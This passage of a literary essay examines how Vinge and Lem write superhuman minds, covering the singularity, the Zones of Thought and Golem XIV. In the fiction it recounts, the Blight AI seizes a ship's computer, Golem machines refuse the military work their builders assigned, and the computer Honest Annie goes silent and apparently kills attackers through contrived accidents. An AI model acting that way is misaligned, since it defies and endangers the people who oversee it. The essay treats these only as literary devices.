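According to Varga, Vinge's afterword suggests that other species may have already gone through a singularity, which would explain why we hear no signs of them. The silence is puzzling because the galaxy has a huge number of stars and has existed for billions of years. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Vinge told Blaschke in 2003 that the paradox and the singularity were almost "the dual of each other", one about space and the other about time. But silence is poor evidence for transcendence, because we would also hear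 nothing if other civilisations had died out or never existed.

Brierson finds the murderer and a second villain nobody had been looking for, but he never learns what happened to humanity. Vinge had to know who marooned Marta in order to plant the clues, but he didn't have to know what became of everyone else. Readers get the ending they expect from a murder mystery, which probably makes it easier for them to accept that the other mystery is left unsolved.

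Olson counts the lack of an answer as a strength of the book. Stephens thinks Vinge does give one, and writes that humanity "eventually transcended to a new state of being". *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* says that Vinge seems to favour Blumenthal's explanation without endorsing it outright. This is the best reading. Blumenthal knew more about the final years than any other survivor, and Vinge gives him the most carefully built argument, but he left before the event and did not see it.

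### The scale of survivors

Vinge conveys the approach to the singularity most exactly through the travellers' departure dates. Progress was speeding up, so a person who entered a bobble later came from a more advanced society and brought better equipment. Readers can therefore roughly rank the survivors by power according to when they left.

Brierson and most of the colonists are "low-techs", who have the technology of the late twenty-first century. The "high-techs" left around 2200 or soon after. They have links between their brains and computers, bobble generators they control by thought, and medicine that keeps them from ageing, and each has more weapons than a country had in the twentieth century. The low-techs depend on them and resent it.

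Even the high-techs are far from equal. A reader replying to Walton's review remembered two couples from shortly before the end, but warned that the details might be wrong. One couple expected an apocalypse and spent their life savings on the best equipment they could buy. The other left a few months later as if going camping for the weekend, with supplies from a neighbourhood shop. Their machines were much better, and the first couple hated them for it.

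Comparing two shopping trips is a clever way to show acceleration, because the reader doesn't have to understand any of the machines. In Brierson's time, a few months would have made little difference to what a couple could buy, but by the time these couples left, equipment bought with a life's savings could be outdated within months.

The scale also suits how Vinge's characters reach the singularity. He told 3:AM Magazine's *time will tell* that *Marooned in Realtime*, like "Bookworm, Run!", is about intelligence amplification. People were raising their own abilities gradually, so the bobbles could preserve people at every stage. If a computer had instead surpassed human intelligence within a few hours, the survivors would all have had ordinary human intelligence, and Vinge would have had no intermediate cases to show.

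One could plot the scale as a graph of capability against date of departure. The points rise slowly through the twenty-first century and steeply after 2200, and Blumenthal's is the last. The rival theories extend the line differently. If Blumenthal is right, it keeps rising. If aliens came, or a war, it drops to zero the next year. The points are compatible with any of these theories, so the scale makes transcendence easier to imagine but doesn't give it much more support.

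### Blumenthal's last years

Blumenthal came closest to what lay ahead, so he can say the most about it. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* describes his contemporaries as slightly superintelligent people who, early in the twenty-third century, found a way to distil antimatter directly from the Sun. Antimatter is matter with the opposite electric charge, and it destroys itself and an equal mass of ordinary matter on contact. A kilogram of it would release about as much energy as 43 million tonnes of TNT. Making antimatter takes at least as much energy as it gives back, so the Sun is a sensible place to make it because energy is plentiful there.

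This project is an extraordinarily large power station. An engineer today can understand its purpose without knowing how to build it. Blumenthal's society wanted energy, as ours does, and he can explain his work to Brierson, a policeman from the year 2100. In Vinge's later comparison, Brierson is still like Mark Twain, who could understand the modern world if someone explained it to him, and not like a goldfish, which could not.

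Two years later, according to the same post, there were people who found such projects boring. This is the closest Vinge comes to the singularity. He doesn't say what interested them instead, and he doesn't need to, because the reader already knows how far Blumenthal is beyond Brierson and now learns that some people were so far beyond Blumenthal that they had lost interest in the greatest engineering work he could imagine. The reader then has to imagine further steps of the same kind.

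Boredom is also very easy to write, because the novelist only has to mention what bores these people and doesn't have to invent something worth their attention. But boredom is weak evidence of a greater mind, since plenty of teenagers find their parents' work boring without having understood it. The reader accepts that these people have outgrown the Sun because they come later in a progression that has so far only gone upward.

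Vinge had tried another way of hinting at such people in "Original Sin" (1972), which Olson places after the singularity. In the story, humans smuggle longevity drugs to a planet of short-lived, ferocious and very intelligent aliens. One of the humans mentions travel between the stars and adds, "remember spaceships?" They have a single gadget, something like a pile of cloth with lights in it, which they fold and finger until things happen. One of them doesn't dare use it because the police might detect him and could then give him runs of bad luck without knowing exactly where he was.

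The bad luck is a better invention than the cloth. Anyone can describe an unfamiliar object, but a reader who tries to work out how the police could send a man bad luck soon has no idea where to begin. A writer can always show the result of a technology whose principles are out of reach, as the bad luck does. In *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge gave up some of that strangeness. Brierson can talk to Blumenthal, and each step on the scale has to be small enough to describe, so the reader sees fewer marvels but gets a clearer sense of direction.

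### What the device costs

The novel is about people who missed the singularity. *Rainbows End*, a Los Angeles Review of Books essay on a later Vinge novel, describes them this way and says they must find a way to reach the singularity themselves. Reason instead says they *escaped* it. The choice between "missed" and "escaped" depends on whether one thinks the characters were lucky to be left behind, and Vinge gives them no way to find out.

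Another drawback of his approach is that the high-techs behave like ordinary people. They have astonishing machines and, in some cases, thousands of years of experience, but their motives are grief, ambition, loneliness and spite. Kirkus Reviews (1986) calls the two villains megalomaniacs, which is a familiar human type. Brierson is near the bottom of the scale, but he beats them through good manoeuvring and a good deal of luck. This is satisfying in a detective story, but it reduces the advantage of a century of progress, which should be overwhelming by Blumenthal's account, mostly to firepower so that a human being can win.

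The most intimate record of a high-tech mind is the diary Marta keeps while she is marooned. Walton says it is what makes the book so re-readable, and it also holds the key to the murder. But Marta writes it after losing her machines, when her problems are ones any reader can understand: food, dangerous animals, age and having no one to talk to. Vinge gives her a voice of her own only after reducing her to something closer to ordinary human abilities, as he had done less cruelly to Roger Pollack at the end of *True Names*.

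Olson says the book leaves out the singularity because neither Vinge nor anyone else could write about it, since "if they could, it wouldn't be a Singularity". That makes the claim true by definition, so it doesn't show that people in 2250 would really have been beyond description. A writer with no ideas about the twenty-third century could have left the same gap. Vinge's gap is more convincing because the scale of survivors shows the reader a few definite steps leading up to it.

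### Extinction, rapture and the critics

Reviewers liked the book, with some reservations. Kirkus Reviews thought it easily Vinge's best work so far. It won the Prometheus Award, a prize for libertarian science fiction, in 1987. *Publishers Weekly* thought it failed as a mystery because most of the characters were little more than stick figures. SF Encyclopedia praises the plotting but finds the background cold. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, a 2024 tribute, says the book has in many ways the best characterisation of any of his novels. Critics may disagree about the characters because some were thinking of Marta and others of the suspects.

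Critics also disagree about what kind of event the disappearance is. In Olson's plot summary, civilisation collapses and humanity dies out, leaving "a dead, wasted world", though he adds that nobody ever discovers what happened. SF Encyclopedia describes the same Earth as a playground abandoned by an evolving humanity. The ruins would look alike in both cases. The characters usually call the event the Extinction, and Blumenthal has to argue against that name before he can argue for his theory.

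Other readers see the novel as a version of the Rapture, the moment in some Protestant traditions when believers are taken up to heaven and everyone else stays behind. SF Encyclopedia's entry on the singularity traces the joke that the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds" to a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* calls Vinge's survivors "Left Behind", after a popular series of novels about the Rapture. The reader kundor points out that Vinge makes the parallel explicit in *Marooned in Realtime*, twelve years before MacLeod's joke.

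The plot does resemble the Rapture. Nearly everyone vanishes at about the same time, perhaps to a better existence, and a small remnant wonders why it was passed over. But the Rapture sorts people by faith, while Vinge's survivors were left behind because of a date on a timer, and in Brierson's case because of a crime. A believer also knows where the others have gone, and Blumenthal says he can't know that. Vinge told Blaschke that he would rather keep the singularity out of religion until it happened, because mixing them earlier would only be "putting religious claims in new clothing".

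The novel gave Vinge a way past the singularity that would be hard to reuse. If the colony succeeds, its descendants will invent the same things, reach the same point and become impossible to write about, so he would need to bobble another group of characters past it. In *A finite future* (2011), Walton, who thinks the idea of the singularity is "completely kooky", says that since *Marooned in Realtime* Vinge has had to think hard about how to avoid it if he wants people flying around in spaceships and having adventures. In his next novel, he avoided it by changing the laws of physics.

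## A Fire Upon the Deep (1992) and A Deepness in the Sky (1999): physical law that keeps superhuman minds away

In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a mind's location in the galaxy limits how intelligent it can be. Near the centre, nothing can think. Earth lies further out, where people can think but cannot build machines that do. Further out again, machines can match people, and at the galaxy's edge they can far surpass them. Vinge called these regions the Zones of Thought. He told Lightspeed that he devised them to get around the limit the singularity imposes on science-fiction writers. He said they rest on "a magical assumption" that superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain parts of the galaxy.

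| Zone | Intelligence | Automation | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths (the galactic core) | Nothing as clever as a human | Complex machines fail | A ship that strays in never leaves, because its crew can no longer run it |
| Slow Zone (includes Earth) | Living minds of human level | Computers, but no true artificial intelligence | Slower than light |
| Beyond | Human-level minds, living or artificial | Better the further out one goes | Faster than light, from about one light-year a day at the bottom |
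| Transcend (the outer edge) | Superhuman minds, known as Powers | Far more than human | Faster than light |

SF Encyclopedia puts superhuman machines in the Beyond as well, but Vinge told Lightspeed that they were impossible there.

A traveller going outward from the galactic core passes through stages of animals, people, thinking machines and gods. Vinge said he could otherwise have fitted these stages into one universe only as "a progression in time". Arranging them by location let him write about slow starships, fast starships and the singularity in the same novel.

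The Zones also let Vinge include witnesses to a singularity, whom *Marooned in Realtime* had lacked. One civilisation can pass its singularity and move out to the Transcend while its neighbours in the Beyond keep trading, watch it leave and occasionally hear from it.

In his *Introduction* (2020) to a later edition, John Clute traces the Zones to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave*, in which the Earth drifts out of a region that had slowed everyone's nerves. Anderson's change happens once, to the whole world, while Vinge's characters can move back and forth between Zones.

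Vinge had worked out most of this before he had a plot for the novel. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, he recalls writing the novella "The Blabber" over the Christmas holidays of 1987–88. Brown (2017), in *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, describes its setting as a colony world just inside the Slow Zone, settled by people from the Great Lakes region of America. Traders arrive from the Beyond, offering advanced technology in exchange for human cultural artefacts. The colonists can therefore trade for technology that, in an ordinary future history, their descendants would have to invent. The story takes place later than any of the novels that followed it.

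Vinge explains the Depths in *Chapter 7* of the novel through a man who died there. Pham Nuwen, a king's son from a medieval world, became a trader with the Qeng Ho, whose ships reach nearly a third of the speed of light. His last captain reasoned that the most advanced civilisations must live near the galactic core, where the stars are close together and black holes could supply power, and led twenty ships inward. After a thousand years and 250 light-years, the ships began to lose touch with one another, sometimes after computer failures and sometimes after gross incompetence. The survivors blamed a faulty component. Pham thinks that by the end he and his crewmates were staggering around at "about IQ 60", and he remembers fooling with the life support, which is probably what killed them. (At the bottom of the Beyond, a ship could cover the same distance in about eight months.)

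Readers can understand what Pham lost by descending to a lower zone, even though Vinge can't describe what a mind gains in a higher one. Vinge had used the same advantage at the end of *True Names*, when Roger Pollack gave up his powers.

### The birth of the Blight

The novel opens in the Transcend with the birth of a superhuman mind. Vinge begins his *Prolog* (1992) by asking how to explain and describe it, and adds, "Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." Archaeologists from Straumli Realm, a human civilisation, have found an archive lost for five billion years. They follow its recipes for building faster and faster computers, and in doing so they assemble the Blight, an old and malignant intelligence.

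An annotated edition of *A Fire Upon the Deep* includes Vinge's working notes beside the text. One reads, "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV -- too bad!" He wrote a few pages from the Blight's point of view anyway, and they are the novel's most direct attempt to write a superhuman character, which Campbell had said nobody could do.

Vinge portrays the superhuman mind through two smaller ones. They are copies of two of the archaeologists, running in the network where it is growing, and they must avoid its notice. On some parts of the network they shrink until they can almost remember being human. They talk like worried people, and one of them thinks of smuggling out a weapon.

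The Blight then discovers the plot. It searches the archaeologists' inventory and finds that someone loaded a data container onto their frigate a hundred hours earlier. The frigate has just taken off and will jump to safety in three seconds. The Blight has only a communications laser, too weak to melt steel at that range. It sweeps the beam over the hull until it finds a sensor that the ship's computer can't ignore, then sends code that takes over the ship. But the jump has already begun mechanically, and without a computer to control it the frigate blows up. A clumsy container ship full of sleeping children escapes at the same moment, and the Blight scarcely notices.

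Vinge shows all of this to the reader, and a computer-security engineer could follow every step. The speed is superhuman, but Vinge could plan the tactics at leisure. He also gives both feats to lesser parts of the Blight. The search of the inventory happens "Below the level of supreme consciousness". The frigate's computers are so primitive that the programs that seize it are "not even human equivalent", and the supreme consciousness can only watch.

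The reader has to take the rest on trust, because Vinge conveys how much the Blight thinks but reveals almost nothing of what it thinks. He writes that it was greater than anything humans could imagine and that a few seconds brought more change than ten thousand years of human civilisation. A billion trillion constructions grow out of the walls, but he doesn't describe what any of them does. He says that for the growing mind each hour was longer than all the time before it, and a little later that each second was, which means its experience was doubling at shorter and shorter intervals.

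Vinge reports the Blight's feelings, though he describes them as "more, and less, than a human might feel". He then writes "Try emotions" and goes through elation, horror, frustration, suspicion and relief, using "try" to show that these words are approximations. But he gives each feeling an ordinary cause. The Blight is horrified because it nearly died and suspicious because mere humans fooled it. In a draft he had asked what emotion a fungus would need, since it simply spreads. He cut this stranger and perhaps better idea because it clashed with a later description.

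The Blight also wrongly believes it has destroyed the weapon, which was on the container ship. Vinge makes the mistake believable by giving the Blight blind spots that an unknown enemy had built into the recipes long before. The archaeologists and their copies therefore have help from another superhuman designer, whom the reader never meets.

### Rumours, theology and a human mouthpiece

After the prologue, Vinge mostly shows the Powers through what other people believe about them. Civilisations in the Beyond exchange messages on the Known Net, which its users call the Net of a Million Lies. It resembles Usenet, the text-based discussion network of the 1980s. In Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, Vinge said he had a technical excuse for such an old-fashioned network, because faster-than-light links might well be as slow as the Internet of the 1980s. The slow links also help the plot,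 since news of the Blight arrives as short texts from strangers.

In one message, which hur.st reproduces, the senders guess at the Blight's history by analogy with network security. They suppose that it existed once before, that someone defeated it and destroyed every known copy of its recipe, and that the humans stumbled on a surviving copy in an archive that had dropped off the Net. The prologue shows that this is a good guess, which the senders could make without knowing how the Blight thinks because they knew how dangerous programs survive.

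Other correspondents claim that the Blight spreads through human beings and may have created them for that purpose. Fanatics who believe this destroy the largest human civilisation in the Beyond. Both groups have roughly the same scraps of evidence, and nobody in the Beyond has the account that the prologue gives readers.

Scholars there call the study of the Powers Applied Theology. Nobody doubts that the Powers exist, but few stay interested in lesser beings long enough to explain themselves, so scholars rely on messages, visitations and inference, as theologians do. They can compare how different Powers behave without claiming to know why.

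The novel's other important Power, Old One, wants to know about the Blight and speaks through Pham Nuwen, a man it has pieced together from human remains in a wrecked starship. Pham can't be sure that his memories are real. Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian, is attracted to him. As Brown recounts, she goes on a date with him and then finds that she is talking to Old One, which is using him as a terminal. Everything Old One says this way has to pass through one human brain, which greatly restricts what it can say. Vinge could therefore write its lines in ordinary language without implying that it thinks that way.

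Vinge settled on Pham after starting a different version of the novel. In that draft, Straumli Realm was a warlike empire, Ravna was a secret agent working against it, and her ally was a humanoid called Yrdnalf Scrubscooey. Vinge had written as far as the Blight's attack on Relay, the communications hub where Ravna takes refuge, before he decided it was too weak. Pham gave him "a direct witness" to the Slow Zone, the Depths and the Powers, and "a romance that was within my ability to describe".

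Pham doubts that the Transcend is beyond understanding. He has gone from swords to starships and from starships to the Beyond, and each change was almost unimaginable until he had made it. He calls the Transcend "Heaven" and would sell himself to get there, which is close to Hans Moravec's plan to ride the curve. He is also like Mark Twain in Vinge's time machine, since a month after waking he speaks the local trade language with folksy ease. But the earlier moves mainly changed Pham's tools and knowledge. Becoming a Power would transform his mind, and his past success is not much of a guide to whether he could understand that change.

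Most of the novel takes place among characters whose minds are strange but no cleverer than ours. The container ship lands on a world of doglike animals called Tines, which reach human intelligence only in packs of about five to eight. Each pack is one person, whose character changes when a member dies or joins. Vinge told Lightspeed that readers already know dogs both singly and in groups, so he had little to explain. He could write a Tine's thoughts because a pack mind is different from a human one but not superior to it. Campbell's objection applies only to superior minds, so it doesn't rule out writing very alien ones.

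### A weapon that moves the border

The weapon on the container ship is called the Countermeasure. Ravna and Pham reach it on the Tines' world, at the bottom of the Beyond, with the Blight's fleet close behind. Old One, as it died, had filled Pham's head with the knowledge he needs. Pham sets off the Countermeasure, which pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light-years and makes the Blight's kind of thinking physically impossible inside the new border.

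In "Bookworm, Run!", General Pederson feared that people could beat a cleverer mind only by luck. The Countermeasure gives them another way, by taking away the other side's cleverness. The Zones also explain why a god would need a human, since near the bottom of the Beyond a human is about the cleverest thing that still works. As Crosby points out in *RE: Zones of Thought*, a 1996 mailing-list post, Old One can't go down into the Slow Zone to use the weapon, so it has to rebuild a man who can.

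Humans didn't come up with the clever idea behind the Countermeasure, however. Whoever designed it did so long before, and Vinge doesn't explain how it works. He shows people finding, carrying and starting it, which any adventure writer can describe, and then shows the result.

The Countermeasure deprives thousands of civilisations of the ships and machines they depend on, and trillions of people die. It does the same job as the nuclear war in the *Omni* essay, on a much larger scale, by leaving the survivors in a place where nobody can become more than human.

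Vinge never settles whether the Zones are natural. *A finite future* treats them as the work of superhuman minds that divided up the galaxy for reasons the characters can only guess at. If so, superhuman minds made the rule that keeps such minds out of most of the story. The Countermeasure makes an artificial origin plausible, because it shows that someone once knew how to move a Zone border.

*The Children of the Sky* (2011) begins about two years after the Countermeasure and stays on the Tines' world. The rescued children come from a more advanced society than Ravna's, as the interviewer observes in Publishers Weekly's *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011), and they have lost more. The essay *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* sympathises with their longing to regain their thinking tools, even at the risk of freeing the Blight. SF Encyclopedia calls the novel inconclusive, which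 is fair, since the children are still under threat at the end.

### A universe of failed dreams

Vinge left the Powers out of *A Deepness in the Sky*. The novel takes place tens of thousands of years before *A Fire Upon the Deep*, entirely inside the Slow Zone, and its characters have never heard of Zones. They have suspended animation, excellent medicine and ships that travel at a fraction of the speed of light, but after thousands of years they have given up hope of much more. They call the things their ancestors expected and never got, such as artificial intelligence, the Failed Dreams.

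Vinge told Salon that the novel was a look at the universe "if the technological optimists are not right". In that universe, computers can't get past a certain level, and "very large software problems can't be solved." He thought most people in 1999 believed they lived in such a universe.

In *A Deepness in the Sky*, the best technicians are programmer-archaeologists, who work with software that has accumulated in layers over thousands of years. When they need a program, they look for an existing one. Pham Nuwen, here an old man living under a false name, is dangerous largely because he knows what is hidden in the oldest layers of the Qeng Ho's systems. His advantage comes from age and memory, so a novelist can write it by deciding what the old software contains and having Pham remember it.

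The plot follows two human expeditions, one from the Qeng Ho and one from a harsher society, the Emergents, to a star that goes dark for 215 years out of every 250. Both have come because of the Spiders, the intelligent natives of the star's only planet. In the opening chapters, which the publisher reprinted as *Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky* (2023), the Emergents host a dinner. Afterwards the linguist Trixia Bonsol tells Ezr Vinh, a young trader, that their hosts talk like people who own slaves.

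Ezr sensibly answers that technical people make poor slaves: "Without their wholehearted cooperation, things fall apart." Trixia replies that they haven't met all the Emergents' people, and that the paintings in the banquet hall, exact down to individual threads of grass, were not made by anyone happy.

She is right, because the Emergents have found a way round Ezr's argument. They infect people with an engineered disease that lets them fix a person's mind on a single subject. The victims, called the Focused, cooperate wholeheartedly because they have almost stopped wanting anything else. Brown (2017), in *Science Fiction with Something for Everyone*, describes them as another layer of the Emergents' automated systems. Trixia becomes one of the Focused and translates the Spiders' language, a job that a machine would do in the Beyond.

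Focus is a cruel form of intelligence amplification because it raises one ability and suppresses most of the rest of the person. Vinge can portray it without inventing superhuman thoughts. A Focused translator is at most weakly superhuman, since she does what a gifted linguist might do with unlimited patience and no private life.

Brown was disappointed at first by how human the Spiders seemed, until he realised that this was part of the plot. The reader sees the Spiders' lives largely as the Focused translators render them, in terms familiar to humans. Anderson had translated his superior characters' speech for the reader in *Brain Wave*, but Vinge makes the translators characters whose choices affect the story. The Spiders also misunderstand the Focused, mistaking them for artificial intelligences in revolt.

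Nobody can break the law of the Slow Zone, unlike the ban on thinking machines in *Dune*. The competition continues anyway, and the Emergents use Focus to turn people into substitutes for the machines they can't build. Pham is tempted too, because he has always wanted to unite the scattered human worlds in one lasting civilisation, and Focus might make that possible. He finally gives up the plan because he can't justify what Focus does to people.

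### The wrong direction

Readers of the first novel know why the dreams failed, but the Qeng Ho don't. They have studied the golden ages of a hundred civilisations, all of which stopped at the same ceiling, so they reasonably take the ceiling to be a law of nature. That law holds only where they live, but they have no evidence from anywhere else.

SF Encyclopedia notes that the whole story takes place close to the border of the Beyond. Jo Walton guesses in *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (2011) that the strange star is part of a probe sent down from a higher Zone, and that the planet's other marvels are the probe's decayed technology. One of these marvels is an antigravity material that the Spiders dig up. They are in the middle of their own industrial revolution and accept it happily, while the humans have had thousands of years to learn not to expect such things.

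At the end of *A Deepness in the Sky*, Pham sets out towards the galactic core to look for something greater. Readers of *A Fire Upon the Deep* have already heard him describe how such a voyage ends. Walton writes in *A finite future* that the book is cheerful on its own terms and a tragedy only because of what readers know from outside it.

Vinge returned to this kind of future in a February 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation. He told Lightspeed that a science-fiction writer with a firm idea of the future should also work out a plausible story in which that future doesn't happen. He also said the talk was the background to *A Deepness in the Sky*. In his notes, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he calls the period after the disappointment the "Age of Failed Dreams".

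In Vinge's scenario, the singularity fails to arrive because of software. Large software projects fail so badly that money can't disguise it, and customers stop paying for faster computers that they can't use. Manufacturers then improve computers more slowly, and research on new materials stalls for lack of better ones. Data storage keeps improving longest, which leaves people with enormous databases and no programs able to make sense of them. By 2040, elderly nerds in old people's homes are asking where the singularity is.

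Vinge then sketched three longer futures. In "A Return to MADness", named after the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, nuclear war wrecks civilisation in one afternoon. In "The Golden Age", people live long enough to care about the distant future, and the population settles at around three billion, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007). In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. Vinge thought this much more plausible than the golden age and cited his own novel, because the people who matter most in such a history are those who can recover old software.

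In the talk, artificial intelligence never arrives because people never learn to write the programs, whereas in the novel the physics of the Zones prevents it. The Qeng Ho could not tell the difference. *A Deepness in the Sky* therefore hardly needs the magical assumption of the Zones, except for the irony, and a newcomer can read it as a story about a world where software is too hard. Vinge didn't expect to live in that world, and said at the start of his notes that he still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

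### A gimmick, and what it bought

In *Re: Zones of Thought* (1996), part of the same mailing-list exchange as Crosby's post, Damien Sullivan called the Zones "an explicit gimmick" that lets normal humans exist and perceive the glory of the Powers. Crosby objected that there isn't much glory to perceive, and that Vinge seemed more interested in heroism at every level of ability. Both points are largely right. Vinge also called the Zones a "gimmick" when he spoke to Blaschke in 2003, and described them as "a very tunable restriction on progress".

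The physics is weak. In a working note on Chapter 7, Vinge asked whether he had made it plausible that faster-than-light travel and intelligence both depend on the Zones. One of his consultants answered, "Not really, so far". Readers of most hard science fiction have to accept faster-than-light travel, but Vinge also asks them to believe that a brain works worse near the galactic core, which nothing in known science suggests.

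In return, Vinge could set the limit wherever a story needed it. A nuclear war lowers the whole world's technology at once, and only until the survivors rebuild. In the Zones, he could put a medieval war, a starship chase and a dying god in one book, and change what his characters' machines could do by moving the characters a few light-years. He also had to respect the limit once he set it, so Old One can't rescue anybody at the bottom, and Ravna's ship works less well the closer it comes to the children.

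The charge of evasion is fairest if the Zones are supposed to answer Campbell. They limit where a superhuman mind can go, but when Vinge writes one in the prologue he still has to rely on speed, familiar emotions and assertion. He never claimed that the Zones solved that problem. He wanted to write about people in a galactic civilisation and thought that any real one would soon belong to greater minds, so he changed one law of nature and worked out the consequences. A writer who thought the singularity unlikely could have included the starships without putting any limit on minds.

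## Golem XIV (1981) and "Understand" (1991): superhuman minds that speak for themselves

Vinge showed the Blight directly for a few pages and then returned to people who could only guess about it. Stanisław Lem and Ted Chiang each let a superhuman mind speak at length in the first person. In Lem's *Golem XIV*, a military computer loses interest in war and lectures to scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In Chiang's "Understand", a man made superintelligent by a drug narrates his story in the present tense, up to the moment he dies. Both works look like what Campbell said nobody could write.

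### A book in two instalments

Lem published the first half of *Golem XIV* in 1973, in a collection of introductions to books that don't exist. One introduces an album of X-ray photographs, and another a history of machine-written literature. In the English translation, *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem promises the reader "introductions that go nowhere".

Writing only the introduction is a neat way to handle a book by a superhuman author, but Lem also printed Golem's first lecture in full. He published the complete work separately in 1981, adding Golem's last lecture and an afterword, which Telltale Books' *Afterword (Golem XIV)* dates to August of that year. The English edition of *Imaginary Magnitude* includes all of it.

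The foreword, signed by the MIT scientist Irving T. Creve, tells the machine's history as deadpan comedy. The Pentagon wants a strategist better than any general and orders one computer after another. Golem XII refuses to work with a general after measuring his intelligence. Golem XIV announces that it has no interest in American military supremacy. A still more powerful machine, Honest Annie (short for "annihilator"), stops answering anybody. The government has spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers", so called because they compute with light, and lends the two surviving machines to MIT.

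A second introduction defends the builders and raises a difficulty close to Campbell's. A lesser mind can't assemble an obviously greater one, any more than Baron Munchausen could pull himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The builders therefore made an embryo that would improve itself once it passed a certain threshold, much as uranium sustains a chain reaction once it reaches critical mass. Engineers can do this because a machine may keep developing without them, but a fictional character can't develop without its author, so Lem had to write the adult Golem himself.

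### What Golem says about evolution

In its first lecture, Golem looks at human beings in three ways, beginning with their history. Animals know from birth what to do, but people don't, and they have filled the gap with cultures. They credited gods and spirits with these inventions, because a culture loses much of its authority once its members realise they made it up.

Golem then judges the human body as engineering. It argues that organisms are temporary carriers of the genetic code, which outlasts them. Natural selection preserves any organism that passes the code on, however clumsy its design, so the quality of the designs has fallen over time. Golem states this as a law: "the construction is less perfect than what constructs". An alga turns sunlight directly into living matter, whereas an eagle has to eat mice that have eaten plants. Living things are brilliantly engineered at the scale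 of single molecules, but their bodies rely on pumps, levers and bellows, and one blocked artery can kill an animal. The brain began as a controller for bodies that had become too complicated to function without one.

Readers can dispute this argument. An eagle with photosynthetic wings would collect perhaps twenty watts in full sun, and flapping flight takes several times that, so eagles may eat mice because photosynthesis wouldn't give them enough energy, not because they are badly designed. Golem might answer that a competent designer would have improved photosynthesis too. Readers can't dispute the Blight's reasoning in this way, because Vinge doesn't include any of its arguments.

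The thinking is nevertheless human. In *Lem at Amazon*, Lem calls the thesis about organisms and the genetic code his own and says he published it three years before Richard Dawkins, who made a similar idea famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). The idea is striking, but it isn't beyond human reach if two people published versions of it within three years of each other.

In the third part, Golem describes the future through a fable about a traveller at a crossroads. A sign says that he will lose his head if he turns left and perish if he turns right, and that he can't go back. People who turn left accept the discoveries of greater minds without understanding them, and so give up their own intelligence. People who turn right rebuild themselves as greater minds and stop being human, which is roughly what Hans Moravec hoped to do. People could also stay at the crossroads, but they would feel like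 prisoners now that they knew their limits.

Here Golem stops giving reasons. It tells the audience that it could not fit the proofs into their language, so it has only stated its conclusions. Earlier it offers a parable about Shakespeare in place of a proof that would take months. In its last lecture, it claims to see its own workings more clearly than glass but says this isn't the place to explain how. Lem is fairly open about where the reasoning ends, though he blames the audience's limitations for it.

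### A leviathan the size of a flea

Lem offers several explanations for why a human can read these lectures. In the foreword, Creve says that most of Golem's utterances are unsuitable for publication, some because nobody alive would understand them and others because they require specialist knowledge. The published book therefore contains only the easy parts of a record that would fill about 6,700 pages. In the early sessions, Golem's remarks suddenly became too hard to follow, which the scientists called its "escape". Golem later learned to be careful with people, like a trained elephant playing with them.

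Golem says that talking to humans is like "giving birth to a leviathan through the eye of a needle", which is possible if the leviathan is small enough, but then it looks like a flea. Golem also explains that it chose a preacher's style, full of metaphor, because that style reached the widest audience.

The explanation is believable because people do something similar. A physicist talking to a ten-year-old uses words the child knows, but the child may still notice how easily the physicist handles an unexpected question. Lem's lectures are monologues, so the reader has little chance to see Golem handle one. Creve reports that Golem can predict well in advance what a person will say, and that it used to demolish famous experts with leading questions, but he includes no transcript of either.

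Lem uses numbers to suggest how much of Golem's mind its lectures leave out. Lamps in the conference room show visitors how much of its attention they have, usually between a hundredth and a tenth. According to the instructions for newcomers, Golem thinks more than a million times faster than a person. Lem could take his time writing its lines, and he published the last lecture eight years after the first.

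His explanation can excuse anything. Lem's scientists, like the narrator of *Odd John*, take their failure to understand a superhuman mind as a sign of its greatness. In the afterword, dated 2047, one of Creve's former colleagues reports that critics found the last lecture badly constructed, complaining that Golem repeated itself, dwelt on unnecessary details and then rushed the important points. The colleague replies that Golem was saying goodbye, and that parts of the lecture were meant for Creve alone. Lem is in effect criticizing his own work and answering the criticism. A reader can't tell whether the lecture is clumsy or has a hidden purpose, because the text would be the same either way.

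Golem falls silent the night after that lecture. At 2:10 a.m. it draws ninety per cent of its permitted power for nine minutes, then uses none. Nobody finds out whether it went somewhere or destroyed itself trying. Golem had already told its audience that a greater mind might stop talking because, once the gap is large enough, it can't tell the weaker mind anything that matters, and every simplification ruins the sense. It had been the weaker mind itself when it tried to communicate with Honest Annie and was disappointed.

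Annie may have caused a series of accidents that befall a group of terrorists planning to blow up both machines with a truckload of dynamite. First the truck's brakes jam, and then a radio transmitter fails. Two of the group catch meningitis, others are burned in a fire, and an explosion kills four more. The accidents happen further and further from MIT. Creve's colleague compares Annie to someone swatting flies with no interest in what the flies wanted. Annie is a more convincing superhuman than Golem, largely because Lem keeps her offstage and never has to write dialogue for her.

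Lem wanted Golem to consider subjects that "slightly went over the boundary of human thought". The description of *Golem XIV* on his official site, Lem.pl, says that Golem "infinitely overshadows" human intelligence, but "slightly" suits the lectures better, and Golem itself claims only to stand a few rungs higher on the ladder. Lem said that Golem's opinions were mostly his own, exaggerated, though he did not share its view that human emotions are redundant.

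*Golem XIV* therefore narrows Campbell's objection without refuting it. A writer can let a superhuman character speak at length if the character has a reason to talk down to its audience. Lem shows what Golem says to people, but not what it thinks when it isn't talking to them.

### Four doses of hormone K

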